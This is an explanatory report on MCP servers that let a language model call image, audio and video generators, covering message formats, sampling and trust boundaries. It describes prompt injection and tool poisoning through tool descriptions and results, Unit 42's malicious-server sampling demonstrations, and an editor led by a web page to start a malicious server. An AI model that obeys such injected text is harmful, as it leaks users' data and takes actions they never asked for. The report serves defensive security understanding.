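# Calling other generative models through Model Context Protocol servers: how it works and what the security risks are

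## What is an MCP server, and why would one model call another through it?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external programs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers its services over the protocol. One server might search a company's files, another might book meetings, and another might pass a written description to an image model and send back the picture. In the last case, one generative model has called another, because a language model wrote the request and a different model, often controlled by a different company, made the picture.

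The Model Context Protocol (2026) project compares its standard to a USB-C port, which connects many kinds of device with one type of plug. The comparison conveys the standard's convenience better than its risk, which is that a language model reads whatever arrives through the connection and may act on it.

### What a language model reads

A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and produces more text one token at a time. Everything it takes in for a reply is its context. In a chat application, the context usually begins with instructions from the application's developer, which the user doesn't normally see. The conversation so far comes next, along with any files the user has attached and anything else the application has added. Many models also accept pictures, which software converts into numbers and places in the same sequence as the words. The model can use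 only the facts in its context and what it learned in training.

On its own, such a model can only write. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model lists steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model guesses at what has happened in between. With tool calling, the user no longer has to carry out the steps. The application adds a list of tools to the context, with each tool's name, a description of what it does and when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. When a tool looks useful, the model writes a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The application recognises this text as a request, has the tool run, and adds the result to the context. The model can then use the result as it continues writing.

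Suppose a teacher asks an assistant for a poster for the school play. The model's context already includes the definition of an image tool whose only input is a written prompt. The model writes a request with perhaps eighty words on layout, colours and lettering. The application sends the request, gets a picture back and adds it to the conversation. The model may then find that the poster's title is misspelt and call the tool again. Throughout, the language model only writes text. Other software opens the network connections and runs the code, so any safeguard outside the model has to be in that software.

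### Host, client and server

In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor, and the server is the program that offers tools. The client is a part of the host that exchanges messages with only one server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to a server from Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a server that reads local files. A server can run on the user's machine or on someone else's.

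The "calling model" here is the language model that works inside the host's conversation, plans the task and decides which tools to call. The "generator" is the image, audio or video model that does the work behind a tool. The generator sits behind the server and has no role of its own in the protocol. The server's operator may run the generator on their own hardware or forward the request to another company. The main fields of a tool definition are a name, a title, a description and the schema, and none of them has to identify the model behind the tool. To the calling model, a request to a video generator therefore looks much like a request to a weather service.

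According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host decides which connections to permit, enforces consent requirements and keeps the full conversation history. Servers should receive only the information they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the teacher's case, the image server receives the eighty-word prompt but not the rest of the chat, unless the calling model copies some of it into the prompt.

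That isolation is incomplete. The host combines the tool definitions from every connected server into one list for the calling model to choose from, and it returns every server's results to the same conversation. Text from an image server can therefore affect what the model does with an email server, even though the two servers never exchange a message.

### Why hand the picture to another model?

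The most obvious reason for one model to call another is that many language models output only text. Some can produce pictures or speech directly, but a user may still prefer a specialised generator for its style, price or handling of lettering. Specialised generators also improve quickly, so the best one for a given job may change from month to month.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, argues for delegation in *Upskill your LLMs with Gradio MCP Servers* (2025) by comparing MCP servers to phone apps. A phone cannot edit a photograph until its owner installs an app that can. Hugging Face's site hosts thousands of small applications, called Spaces. Most do one specialised job with one model, and many can act as MCP tools. The article's example is FLUX.1 Kontext, a model that edits a picture according to a plain instruction. A user uploads a portrait, asks for blue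 hair, and gets the same portrait back with blue hair.

A month later, in August 2025, Hugging Face (2025) gave three advantages of connecting Claude to image generators in this way:

- Claude can help to write detailed prompts, which may improve the pictures.
- Claude can look at the result and help to refine it over several attempts.
- The user can easily swap in the newest generator, or the one that best suits the job.

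The article paired two image generators with different strengths. FLUX.1 Krea is designed to produce natural photographs without the plastic skin and heavy colours of many AI images, while Qwen-Image is good at lettering, which makes it useful for posters and signs. A user can keep both enabled and ask Claude to generate the same street scene with each.

Hugging Face is promoting its own service here, and it offered sample pictures but no comparison of results with and without Claude's help. The claim about prompts is still plausible, since generators tend to do better with more detail than most people care to type. The claim about refinement holds only if the calling model actually receives the picture. One reader commented under the article that the only available tool returned a link, which the assistant might not be able to see. In that case, the user would again have to describe the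 faults themselves.

Easy swapping is the advantage that depends most on a common protocol, but the host's maker can still limit it by deciding which servers are easy to add. For example, Hugging Face updated its article in October 2025 to tell readers that, after Anthropic changed the policy for its connector directory, they would have to enter the server's address by hand to generate images from Claude.

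The same advantages also create the security problem. A model that looks at a returned picture takes in material from a third party, and a user who can change generators in a minute can come to depend on an operator they know nothing about.

### From HuggingGPT to MCP

Language models were calling other models well before MCP. In March 2023, Chenfei Wu and colleagues at Microsoft presented Visual ChatGPT, which connected ChatGPT to a set of image models. ChatGPT could not process images at the time, so the system referred to each image by a file name. A component called the prompt manager gave ChatGPT a written description of what each image model could do and what inputs it needed. ChatGPT then chose a model, specified the file to work on, and received the name of a new file.

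Later that month Yongliang Shen and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Microsoft, published HuggingGPT, which drew on the much larger catalogue of models at Hugging Face. ChatGPT split the user's request into tasks and picked a model for each one. The system then ran the chosen models, and ChatGPT wrote an answer from their outputs. ChatGPT picked models by reading descriptions that their developers had written. A language model using MCP also relies on developers' descriptions to choose what to call.

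Chat products adopted a simpler version of the idea. From October 2023, paying ChatGPT users could ask for a picture in conversation, and ChatGPT would write a prompt and pass it to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image model. OpenAI ran both models and the connection between them, so users had far fewer parties to trust, but they couldn't substitute another company's image generator.

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra, then at Anthropic, proposed an open protocol to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a way to reach data in business tools, document stores and code repositories without building a custom connector for each new source. Generative models raise the same problem. If ten applications are each to work with fifty generators, and every pairing needs its own connector, developers would have to write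 five hundred connectors. With a shared protocol, the ten applications and fifty servers each implement it once, for sixty implementations in total.

MCP standardised the whole exchange between an application and a tool it wasn't built to use. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes a documented way for the application to find out which operations a remote system offers, invoke one, and get a structured answer. Visual ChatGPT relied on connections its builders had written themselves for their chosen models, and HuggingGPT was tied to one catalogue. An MCP host, by contrast, can add a new generator from an unknown developer while it is running, without any change to its own code. Most of the protocol's value comes from this openness, but it also means that the text describing a tool may come from someone the host's developer never considered.

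The protocol left Anthropic's sole control in December 2025, when it joined the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change was to make the protocol stateless, meaning that each request carries all the protocol information a server needs to process it, so an operator can spread traffic over many machines.

Use of the protocol has grown very fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits, the code libraries people use to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. In July 2026, the maintainers had reported close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Total downloads have passed 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them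 in the past year, and over 2,500 people have contributed to the project.

Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but counts of actual calls also show growth. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, without giving the January number. None of these figures separates calls to generative models from calls to calendars and databases, so the share of traffic that comes from one model calling another is unknown.

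Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes, among other features, long-running tasks and "skills", which are written guidance that a server supplies alongside its tools and that Claude loads when needed. Anthropic says it wants Claude to work with a server more as it would with another agent, learning from it and delegating to it. Skills are attractive for a music or video service because its operator knows best how to get good results from it, but they also give the operator more room to write text that the calling model will follow.

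### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text or media from a third party that a model treats as instructions. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence asking AI assistants to forward the user's latest emails. If the model forwards them, the injection has worked, and whoever wrote the page needed neither a password nor a flaw in the application's code.

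The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

Language models have no such separation. They receive the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results in one stream of tokens. Applications mark where each part begins and ends, and developers train their models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens in the same stream, and training gives a model only a tendency to follow them, which well-chosen text can sometimes override.

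A model also cannot ignore every instruction that comes from a server, because tool use depends on following some of them. If a tool description specifies picture sizes in pixels, the model should comply. If a call returns an error and a request for a shorter prompt, the model should shorten the prompt. The model has to judge from the text alone which instructions serve the user's task and which serve somebody else.

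The operator of an image server can add text to the calling model's context in at least two ways. The first is the tool description, which is in the context before the teacher asks for a poster. Hiding instructions there is known as tool poisoning. The second is the tool result, which arrives after the call and can include text alongside the picture that the model may act on.

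## What passes between the two models when one asks for a picture, a voice or a video?

Tool descriptions and tool results both arrive as ordinary messages. The following example shows what they look like. Suppose a small company is about to launch an electric kettle called the Fern, and someone in marketing asks an assistant for a poster. The host is connected to three servers. The image server belongs to an outside company and passes prompts to a generator. The file server can read a private company folder, which holds photographs of the kettle and a price list that nobody outside the company should see yet. The email server can read and send mail from the user's account.

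The poster needs only the image server, and perhaps one photograph from the private folder. But the calling model can use all three servers in the same conversation.

### One poster, message by message

MCP messages use JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Without its routine fields, such as the protocol version that every request repeats, the client's first message to the image server is very short:

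```json
{ "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server replies with its tools. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* sets out, the reply might contain this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "generate_image",
    "description": "Create a picture from a written prompt. Put any lettering in quotation marks.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
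      "properties": {
        "prompt": { "type": "string" },
        "width": { "type": "integer" },
        "height": { "type": "integer" }
      },
      "required": ["prompt"]
    }
  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
}
```

The `ttlMs` value is a hint that the client can reuse this list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, before requesting it again. The host copies the name, description and schema into the calling model's context, next to those of the file and email tools. This gives the calling model a sentence of advice from the image server's operator before the generator runs.

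Real tool descriptions contain similar advice. Glama's *ElevenLabs MCP Server*, an entry in a directory of servers, reproduces the description of a text-to-speech tool. The description states that the sound file goes to the user's desktop by default and that a call can give a voice's name or its ID but not both, and it includes a warning about cost. Software can also generate tool descriptions. Hugging Face's *Spaces as MCP servers* explains that when a programmer switches on MCP support for an application, the software builds the tool definition from the existing code, including the comment that explains each function. The model then acts on comments that may have been written for other programmers.

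The calling model now writes the prompt. The user may have asked only for "something calm", and the model fills in the rest:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "generate_image",
    "arguments": {
      "prompt": "Poster of a matt green electric kettle on a pale oak table, soft morning light from the left. Large lettering at the top: \"The Fern Kettle\".",
      "width": 1024,
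      "height": 1536
    }
  }
}
```

If the model had read the price list for background and included the launch price in this prompt, the outside company would have the price too. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, clients should show users a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to catch such leaks.

A photograph of the real kettle is harder to send. The model writes its arguments one token at a time, so it can't realistically copy out a picture that would run to millions of characters, but it can write a much shorter link. Gradio, the software library behind many Hugging Face Spaces, accepts input pictures as full web addresses by default. For files on the user's own disk, it offers a small upload server that sends a file to the remote application and returns a link for the next call. The assistant decides when to upload, so Gradio recommends giving the upload server access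 to as narrow a folder as possible. For the kettle company, that should be a folder that holds only the product photographs.

Once the generator has finished, the image server returns a result:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Created image img_7c1e." },
      { "type": "image", "data": "iVBORw0KGgo...", "mimeType": "image/png" }
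    ],
    "structuredContent": { "image_id": "img_7c1e" },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host decodes the string in `data` and, if the calling model accepts images, passes it the picture. Suppose the lettering reads "The Fern Kettel". The model can see the mistake and ask for a correction, but it has to specify which picture to correct. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to tell it that two calls belong together. The image server therefore put an ID in its result, and the calling model copies that ID into the next call:

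```json
{
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "edit_image",
    "arguments": {
      "image_id": "img_7c1e",
      "instruction": "Correct the lettering to \"The Fern Kettle\". Change nothing else."
    }
  }
}
```

An ID of this kind is called a handle. The protocol treats it as an ordinary string, returned in one call's result and passed as an argument in a later call. The Agentic AI Foundation favors handles because the model can see them, reason about them and pass them from one tool to another, which it couldn't do with session data hidden in the connection. However, the server's developer has to decide who owns a handle and how long it lasts. Model Context Protocol suggests stating the lifetime in the tool description, where the model can read it, and checking on every call that the caller has a right to the object. On a server without logins, the only proof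 of that right is having the handle, so handles there should be random and short-lived.

If the server had rejected the picture's size, it would have returned `"isError": true` with a sentence explaining the problem. The specification recommends passing such errors to the calling model so that it can adjust its inputs and try again.

### What a result can contain

In MCP, a resource is a file or other piece of data that a server makes available at an address.

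| Form | What it carries | Possible use in the kettle job |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words | A note that the poster is ready, or an error |
| Image | Encoded picture data and its format | The poster |
| Audio | Encoded sound data and its format | A voice-over for a radio advertisement |
| Resource link | An address and a name, with an optional description | A link to a finished video |
| Embedded resource | A file's contents together with its address | The video file itself |
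| Structured content | JSON values for software to read | The picture's ID |

One result can combine several of these. The server can also mark an item as intended for the user, the assistant or both, and a host may use that mark to select what to show the calling model.

Structured content can still carry instructions to the calling model, even when the server publishes a schema and the client checks the values against it. The check covers only the shape of the data, so a field that accepts any string accepts a paragraph of instructions. The specification also recommends that servers repeat structured content as plain text for older clients, so the calling model may well receive it in that form anyway.

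Video has no type of its own. A server that makes a six-second clip of the kettle boiling has to embed the file as a resource or return a link:

```json
{
  "type": "resource_link",
  "uri": "image-server://videos/fern-kettle.mp4",
  "name": "fern-kettle.mp4",
  "description": "Six-second clip of the kettle boiling",
  "mimeType": "video/mp4"
}
```

### Sending the file or sending a link

JSON is text, so a server has to encode a picture's raw bytes as text before putting them inside a message. The usual method, base64, takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits. Six bits can take 64 different values, and base64 assigns a character to each. Every three bytes of the picture therefore become four characters, each of which takes one byte to send.

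A 3 MB poster contains a million groups of three bytes, so it becomes four million characters, or 4 MB. In general, *n* bytes become 4 × ⌈*n*/3⌉ characters, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra third matters little for a poster, but a 60 MB video grows to 80 MB, and the client has to receive all of it in one JSON message.

The host also needs to decode the data before the calling model gets it. A host that treated the string as ordinary text would fill the model's context with noise. At the common rule of thumb of four characters to a token, four million characters would take up a million tokens, and random-looking text usually takes up more.

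A link avoids both problems because the message stays small and the client can fetch the file when it needs it. Model Context Protocol also lets a link include the file's size, so a client can refuse a huge download in advance. But until something fetches the file, the calling model has only a name and a description written by the server. If the host can't fetch the file, or the model can't process video, the model may report that the clip is finished without having seen any of it. A link can also expire or later lead to a different file, whereas a picture inside the message is a fixed copy.

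### What three media servers actually return

ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech and audio generation, publishes an MCP server that runs on the user's own machine and sends requests to the company's generators. By default, the server saves each sound file to the user's desktop and returns only the file's path. Users can instead have it return the file in the message, encoded in base64, or both save and return it. The company recommends returning the file in the message for cloud systems and for clients that can't read the user's disk.

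According to Glama's *mcp-hfspace MCP Server*, the mcp-hfspace server by default returned images in the tool result, but saved other files in a working folder and returned their paths. This suited Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, because the model could view the images. Hugging Face's official server, which has since replaced mcp-hfspace, lets users remove images from results if their client handles images badly or they want only text.

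Runware, which sells access to many generators, has a single tool called `run` for pictures, video, sound and 3D models. The calling model looks up the available generators, their prices and the inputs they accept, then chooses one. The catalogue includes versions of models that members of the public have uploaded. Another tool stores media with Runware for use in later jobs, and a separate one retrieves the original request and response of a previous task, so the company keeps some of the user's material after a job finishes. Runware's README lists these tools but doesn't specify whether `run` returns data or links.

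A server's default output format determines whether the calling model can check the generator's work. With mcp-hfspace, the model could inspect a poster and ask for a correction. ElevenLabs' server returns a file path by default, so the model can't tell whether the voice pronounces "Fern" properly unless it has another way to open the file and can process sound. Otherwise, only the user reviews the result. A path is also useful only if the server and the user share a disk, so a remote server has to return data or a link.

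A model can also combine media by calling more than one generator. In a demonstration in Hugging Face's documentation, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, makes a video with sound by using a video generator in one Space and a speech generator in another. It coordinates the two through tool calls.

### Jobs that take minutes

Generating a poster may take a few seconds, but a video can take minutes. The simplest approach is to keep the connection open until the file is ready. Hugging Face's *Five Big Improvements to Gradio MCP Servers* describes how Gradio servers can stream progress reports to the client during the wait. But many clients, and the network equipment between client and server, time out when a connection is silent or slow. ElevenLabs warns developers that slow jobs such as designing a voice can produce a timeout error in a testing program even though the tool has finished.

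The current revision of Model Context Protocol removed the feature that let a client resume a broken response, so if the connection drops, the client has to send the request again as a new one. If the server treats that as a separate order, the kettle company may pay for two videos.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes the alternative, an optional extension to the protocol. The client declares in each request that it supports tasks, and the server decides whether the job is long enough to need one. If so, it replies at once:

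```json
{
  "id": 4,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "task",
    "taskId": "b41f9c52-6d0e-4a7b-9c35-20e1d8fa7743",
    "status": "working",
    "ttlMs": 3600000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 5000
  }
}
```

The client then sends `tasks/get` with the task ID every five seconds, as `pollIntervalMs` suggests. A video that takes three minutes to generate would require about 36 of these requests. When the status changes to `completed`, the reply contains what the original call would have returned, such as the resource link to the clip. The server may discard the task after an hour, the `ttlMs` value. A client that crashes before then can resume polling if it saved the task ID.

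Users can cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and doesn't have to stop the work. If someone cancels an expensive video after ten seconds, the protocol doesn't guarantee that the generator has stopped or that the operator won't charge for the video.

Before tasks existed, developers used one ordinary tool to start a job and another to check on it, and the calling model had to do the checking. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced tasks mentions a team whose model generated false job names if it hadn't listed the real ones first. With tasks, the client's own code keeps the ID and does the checking, so the model doesn't have to supply the ID.

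Since the July revision, the connection no longer links one call to the next. The calling model has to do this itself by copying a handle, such as `img_7c1e`, correctly between calls. A model that can invent a job name can presumably also invent a picture ID. If IDs are random, the damage should be small, because a wrong one will almost always produce an error and the model can try again. But if a server numbers its pictures 1, 2, 3, a wrong ID might make it edit the wrong poster without anyone noticing.

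### When the server needs an answer first

Sometimes the server can't finish a job without more information. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes how this worked before the July revision: the server sent its own request to the client while the original call stayed open. Under the new rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server ends the original call with a result that lists what it needs. For the kettle video, the missing detail might be music:

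```json
{
  "id": 5,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "music": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Should the video have music?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "music": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["music"]
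          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJzdGVwIjoyfQ..."
  }
}
```

The host shows the question to the user. The client then repeats the original call under a new `id`, attaching the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. `requestState` contains the information any of the operator's machines needs to continue the job, in a format that only the server has to parse.

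Under the Model Context Protocol, clients must not read or alter `requestState`, but servers must still treat the copy a client returns as if an attacker had written it, because a malicious client could change "not yet paid" to "paid". If the contents affect permissions or business decisions, the server must protect them with a cryptographic check that detects any change.

A server can also need an answer after a task has started. The task's status then changes to `input_required`, and the client sends the answer in a separate `tasks/update` message without repeating the call. Model Context Protocol requires hosts to treat these questions with the same caution as any others.

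### Sampling, or borrowing the user's model

A server can send questions for the user, and it can also request text from the host's language model. MCP calls this sampling, after the technical term for generating text with a model. The image server might use sampling to shorten the poster's slogan to fit across it, or to translate the slogan into French.

Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* explains that the server then needs no account with a model company. The server supplies the messages for the model to answer, a limit on the answer's length, and optionally a system prompt, text that tells the model how to behave. It can also send preferences, such as low cost over high ability, but the client chooses the model. The specification recommends that users be able to read and edit the request, refuse it, and review the answer before the server gets it.

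A hostile server normally has to influence the calling model through a description or a result, but with sampling it writes the whole prompt. If the client supports the option, the server can also ask it to include context from every connected server. For the kettle company, that would mean material from the private folder and the mailbox. Clients can ignore this request. The project has discouraged the option since November 2025 and will remove it no later than sampling itself.

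Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling. Its researchers built a server that summarised code and connected it to a widely used programming assistant, which they left unnamed. They gave three demonstrations:

- The server added a hidden request for a story to its summary prompt. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense, while the user saw only the summary.
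- The server had the model include a lasting instruction in its answer. The answer entered the main conversation, and the assistant replied to later questions in pirate speech.
- The server added an instruction to use a file-writing tool. The assistant wrote a file to the user's disk and mentioned it only in the middle of the summary, where few users would notice.

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed, because Unit 42 used a single host and reported no success rates. The first attack also depended on that host condensing the tool's output before displaying it, which hid the story. Unit 42 acknowledges that another host might have shown the full text.

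The pirate speech is limited evidence about sampling itself, because the instruction took hold once it was in the main conversation, and a malicious server could have written the same words directly into its tool result. Consuming the user's allowance is closer to a problem with sampling itself, because sampling is meant to let the server use a model that somebody else pays for.

The protocol's maintainers have since decided to retire sampling, partly for security reasons. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that few clients had adopted it in the year and a half since the protocol's release. A correct implementation needs approval screens, rules for choosing a model and support for tools inside the sampling request, which was added later. A server that needs a language model can pay for one instead. Van Gent also judged sampling the most security-sensitive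 of the three features in the proposal, because it gives attackers a way to inject prompts and take data out.

The July 2026 revision adopted the proposal. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), new software shouldn't use sampling, and the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 may remove it. Sampling works until then, but the way servers request it has changed. The proposal promised that messages would stay the same during the transition, but the same revision also abolished requests that a server starts on its own. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a guide for Python programmers, a standalone sampling request now fails on a connection that uses the new revision. A server can still send the request inside an "input required" result, or use the old method on connections that use an older revision. A host that has sampling switched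 on therefore still needs the approval screens.

If the image server's operator follows the official advice and pays for its own language model, it can no longer spend the kettle company's allowance, but the company can no longer read the request and refuse it. The slogan and anything else in the tool's arguments may go to a model provider the user has never heard of, and the protocol doesn't require the server to disclose this.

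## Where are the trust boundaries, and what has gone wrong at them?

The request for the Fern poster crosses at least five trust boundaries, points where data or requests pass between parties that can't fully verify each other.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the receiver can check | What a dishonest party could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and host | The request, approvals and server settings | The user can check only what the host displays | Change the settings, or hide what a call does |
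| Calling model and client | Tool requests, and results on the way back | Whether the tool exists and the inputs fit its schema | Write text that leads the model to request a harmful call |
| Client and server | Prompts, handles and logins, then descriptions and results | The server's address, and the caller's login if the server requires one | Keep the prompt, return instructions, or use someone else's handle |
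| Server and generator provider | The prompt, reference pictures and an account key, then the finished file | The provider can check the key, and the server can check the file's format | Keep the pictures, or use a cheaper generator than the one advertised |
| Provider and file storage | Finished files and links to them | Whether a link is valid | Download the poster with a leaked link, or replace the file |

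One company may run the image server, the generator and the storage, in which case the last two boundaries are internal to that company. The user often can't tell whether one company runs all three.

### Local servers run with the user's permissions

Users have to trust their host application almost completely, because it holds the conversation and starts the servers. A malicious host could do nearly anything, but most published failures involve legitimate hosts whose settings someone else could change.

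Those settings contain a web address for a remote server and a command for a local one. The host runs the command to start the local server as a program on the user's machine. The host and server then exchange messages through standard input and output, a transport MCP calls stdio. The server usually gets the same permissions as the user, and anyone who can edit the command can run their own program. The security firm Cantina notes that the MCP project's guidance lists arbitrary code execution and data loss among the direct risks of local servers.

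MCP Inspector, a tool that developers use to test servers, had a flaw of this kind, listed as CVE-2025-49596 in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the tool accepted unverified inputs, so an attacker could run code on the developer's machine by sending crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed the problem.

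In April 2026 the security company OX reported the same weakness across many products. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes several ways in:

- Some applications let an outsider supply the command. The affected products included Jaaz, an open-source application for making pictures and video, and Fay, a framework for animated "digital humans".
- DocsGPT and Letta showed no option for local servers on their settings pages, but still started one if someone altered the network request by hand.
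- Upsonic and Flowise allowed only certain programs. OX got past this restriction because some of the permitted programs can run other commands that they receive as arguments.
- Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant, could read a web page with hidden instructions, change its own MCP settings and start a malicious server without a single click from the user.

OX estimated that the flaw put as many as 200,000 servers at risk (cited in Kale, 2026, *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*).

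OX traces all of this to one design decision in Anthropic's software development kit, which runs whatever command it receives. The protocol's maintainers don't accept that this is a vulnerability. Under the Model Context Protocol's security policy, a stdio client and its server may run with equal privileges, and attacks between them are out of scope. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects similar replies from other developers. LangChain said the application's author must check untrusted inputs, FastMCP said stdio starts a program by design, and Cursor said users have to accept any settings change. After OX's first report, Anthropic added advice to use stdio adapters with caution.

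*If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* (Hirschberg, 2026) defends the maintainers' side by comparing the risk to one programmers have lived with for years. When they download a code project and open it in an editor, six kinds of settings file may get the chance to run commands.

The maintainers are right about cases where the user chooses the command, since the feature is meant to start programs. But an application that accepts commands from strangers is faulty, and so is an editor that lets a web page rewrite its settings. OX also got past the lists of permitted programs, which suggests that a simple filter in the development kit wouldn't have solved the problem. For the kettle company, installing a local image server carries the same risk as installing any other program from the same developer.

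### The client can't see why the model made a request

When the calling model requests a picture, the client can check that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form. It can't check why the model made the request, because a call prompted by hidden text can be identical to one the user wanted.

This makes MCP prone to the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into doing something that the program has permission to do but they don't. The image server's operator can't open the kettle company's private folder, but the calling model can, through the file server. If text from the image server leads the model to fetch the price list, the file server receives an ordinary request from an authorized client.

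The NSA describes a case involving the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Users gave the server blanket permission to act for them in both their public and private projects, so malicious or compromised tools could read private code and publish it in a public project without the user's knowledge. Checking each step against the user's permission would not have caught this, because the permission covered both reading and publishing.

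In *Why MCP security is different*, Schneider criticizes the protocol because it doesn't identify to the server which user made a request. This criticism is overstated for servers where each user logs in separately, since the login identifies the account. But the login doesn't show whether the account's owner or a stranger's hidden text prompted the call.

Another version of the problem arises when a server forwards login tokens. After a login, software usually proves its permission by attaching a string called a token to each request. Suppose the image server accepts a token that another service issued and forwards it unchanged to the generator's provider. The provider may assume that the image server has already checked it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against this practice, called token passthrough, and the protocol's *Security Considerations* requires a server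 to reject any token that wasn't meant for it. This rule doesn't stop a calling model from misusing a valid token.

### Many remote servers don't require a login

A remote server can block unauthorized callers only if it requires authentication, and many don't. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and got valid answers from 7,973. In a random sample of 100 of these, only one wasn't an MCP server.

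Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a login. Another 2,312 relied on a fixed token or key, and 2,428 used OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one service to access another on their behalf without sharing a password.

The researchers found less harm than the share of open servers suggests. Most of the open servers they examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a customer database that its owner had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

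Other scans give similar results, though they count different things. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that about 70% of exposed servers list all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% return real data when someone calls a tool, and about 10% expose a sensitive system. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* found authentication deficiencies in 380 of 414 servers (92%). That figure isn't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, because the study counts servers that need no credentials separately from servers that merely lack OAuth.

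Strangers can use an open image server to generate pictures on the operator's account. If the server doesn't check who owns a picture, they may also be able to fetch other people's work.

Requiring a login doesn't guarantee security, because developers often implement logins badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over an account. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers could test only servers that accepted new clients automatically and that outsiders could log in to. Automatic client sign-up was the most common weak point, with flaws at 96.6% of the servers.

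The July 2026 revision deprecates this sign-up method, Dynamic Client Registration, in favour of one in which a client identifies itself through a published document. The older method still works for now, according to Model Context Protocol, so existing servers can keep using it.

### A host can trust a result too much

A server that doesn't require a login is exposed to its callers. The client is also at risk, because it has to process whatever the server returns. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat applications, is an example of how this processing can fail even when the calling model makes no mistake.

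OpenClaw searched the text of tool results for a marker followed by the location of a media file, then read the file and sent it to the chat as an attachment. This is convenient when the assistant's own speech or image tool has just saved something. But as OSV's *GHSA-jjgj-cpp9-cvpv* (2026) explains, OpenClaw didn't check which tool had produced the text, so a malicious server could make it send a different file. OpenClaw limited which folders it would read from, but these included the computer's temporary folder, where programs often leave passwords and keys.

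To benefit from this, the attacker would also need to see the chat where the file arrived. The advisory rates the flaw as medium, and version 2026.2.21 fixed it. A similar flaw appeared two months later. OSV's *CVE-2026-41389* (2026) records that versions from 2026.4.7 up to 2026.4.15 again failed to confine media files from tool results to permitted folders.

Training the calling model to resist prompt injection wouldn't have helped in either case, because ordinary code in the host read the marker and sent the file.

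### What the July revision removed, and what it left to developers

Before the July revision, a client attached a session ID to its later requests, and anyone who stole the ID could impersonate the client. The July revision removes both sessions and their IDs, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, which sells network and security services, examined the revision before its release in *The New MCP Specification*. They credit it with ending the theft of protocol sessions, and they welcome its stricter login rules and its limits on a server's ability to interrupt users with unexpected requests.

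However, they argue that server developers now have to make several security decisions themselves. Developers have to make handles hard to guess, check `requestState` for changes, and be wary of the extra information that clients can attach to any request. For example, a carelessly written server might treat a sender as an administrator just because the request labels them as one.

Developers can also copy a tool's inputs into the headers of a web request, so that network equipment can route the request without reading the whole message. If the image server's developer did this with the prompt, every proxy along the way could log the name of the unreleased kettle.

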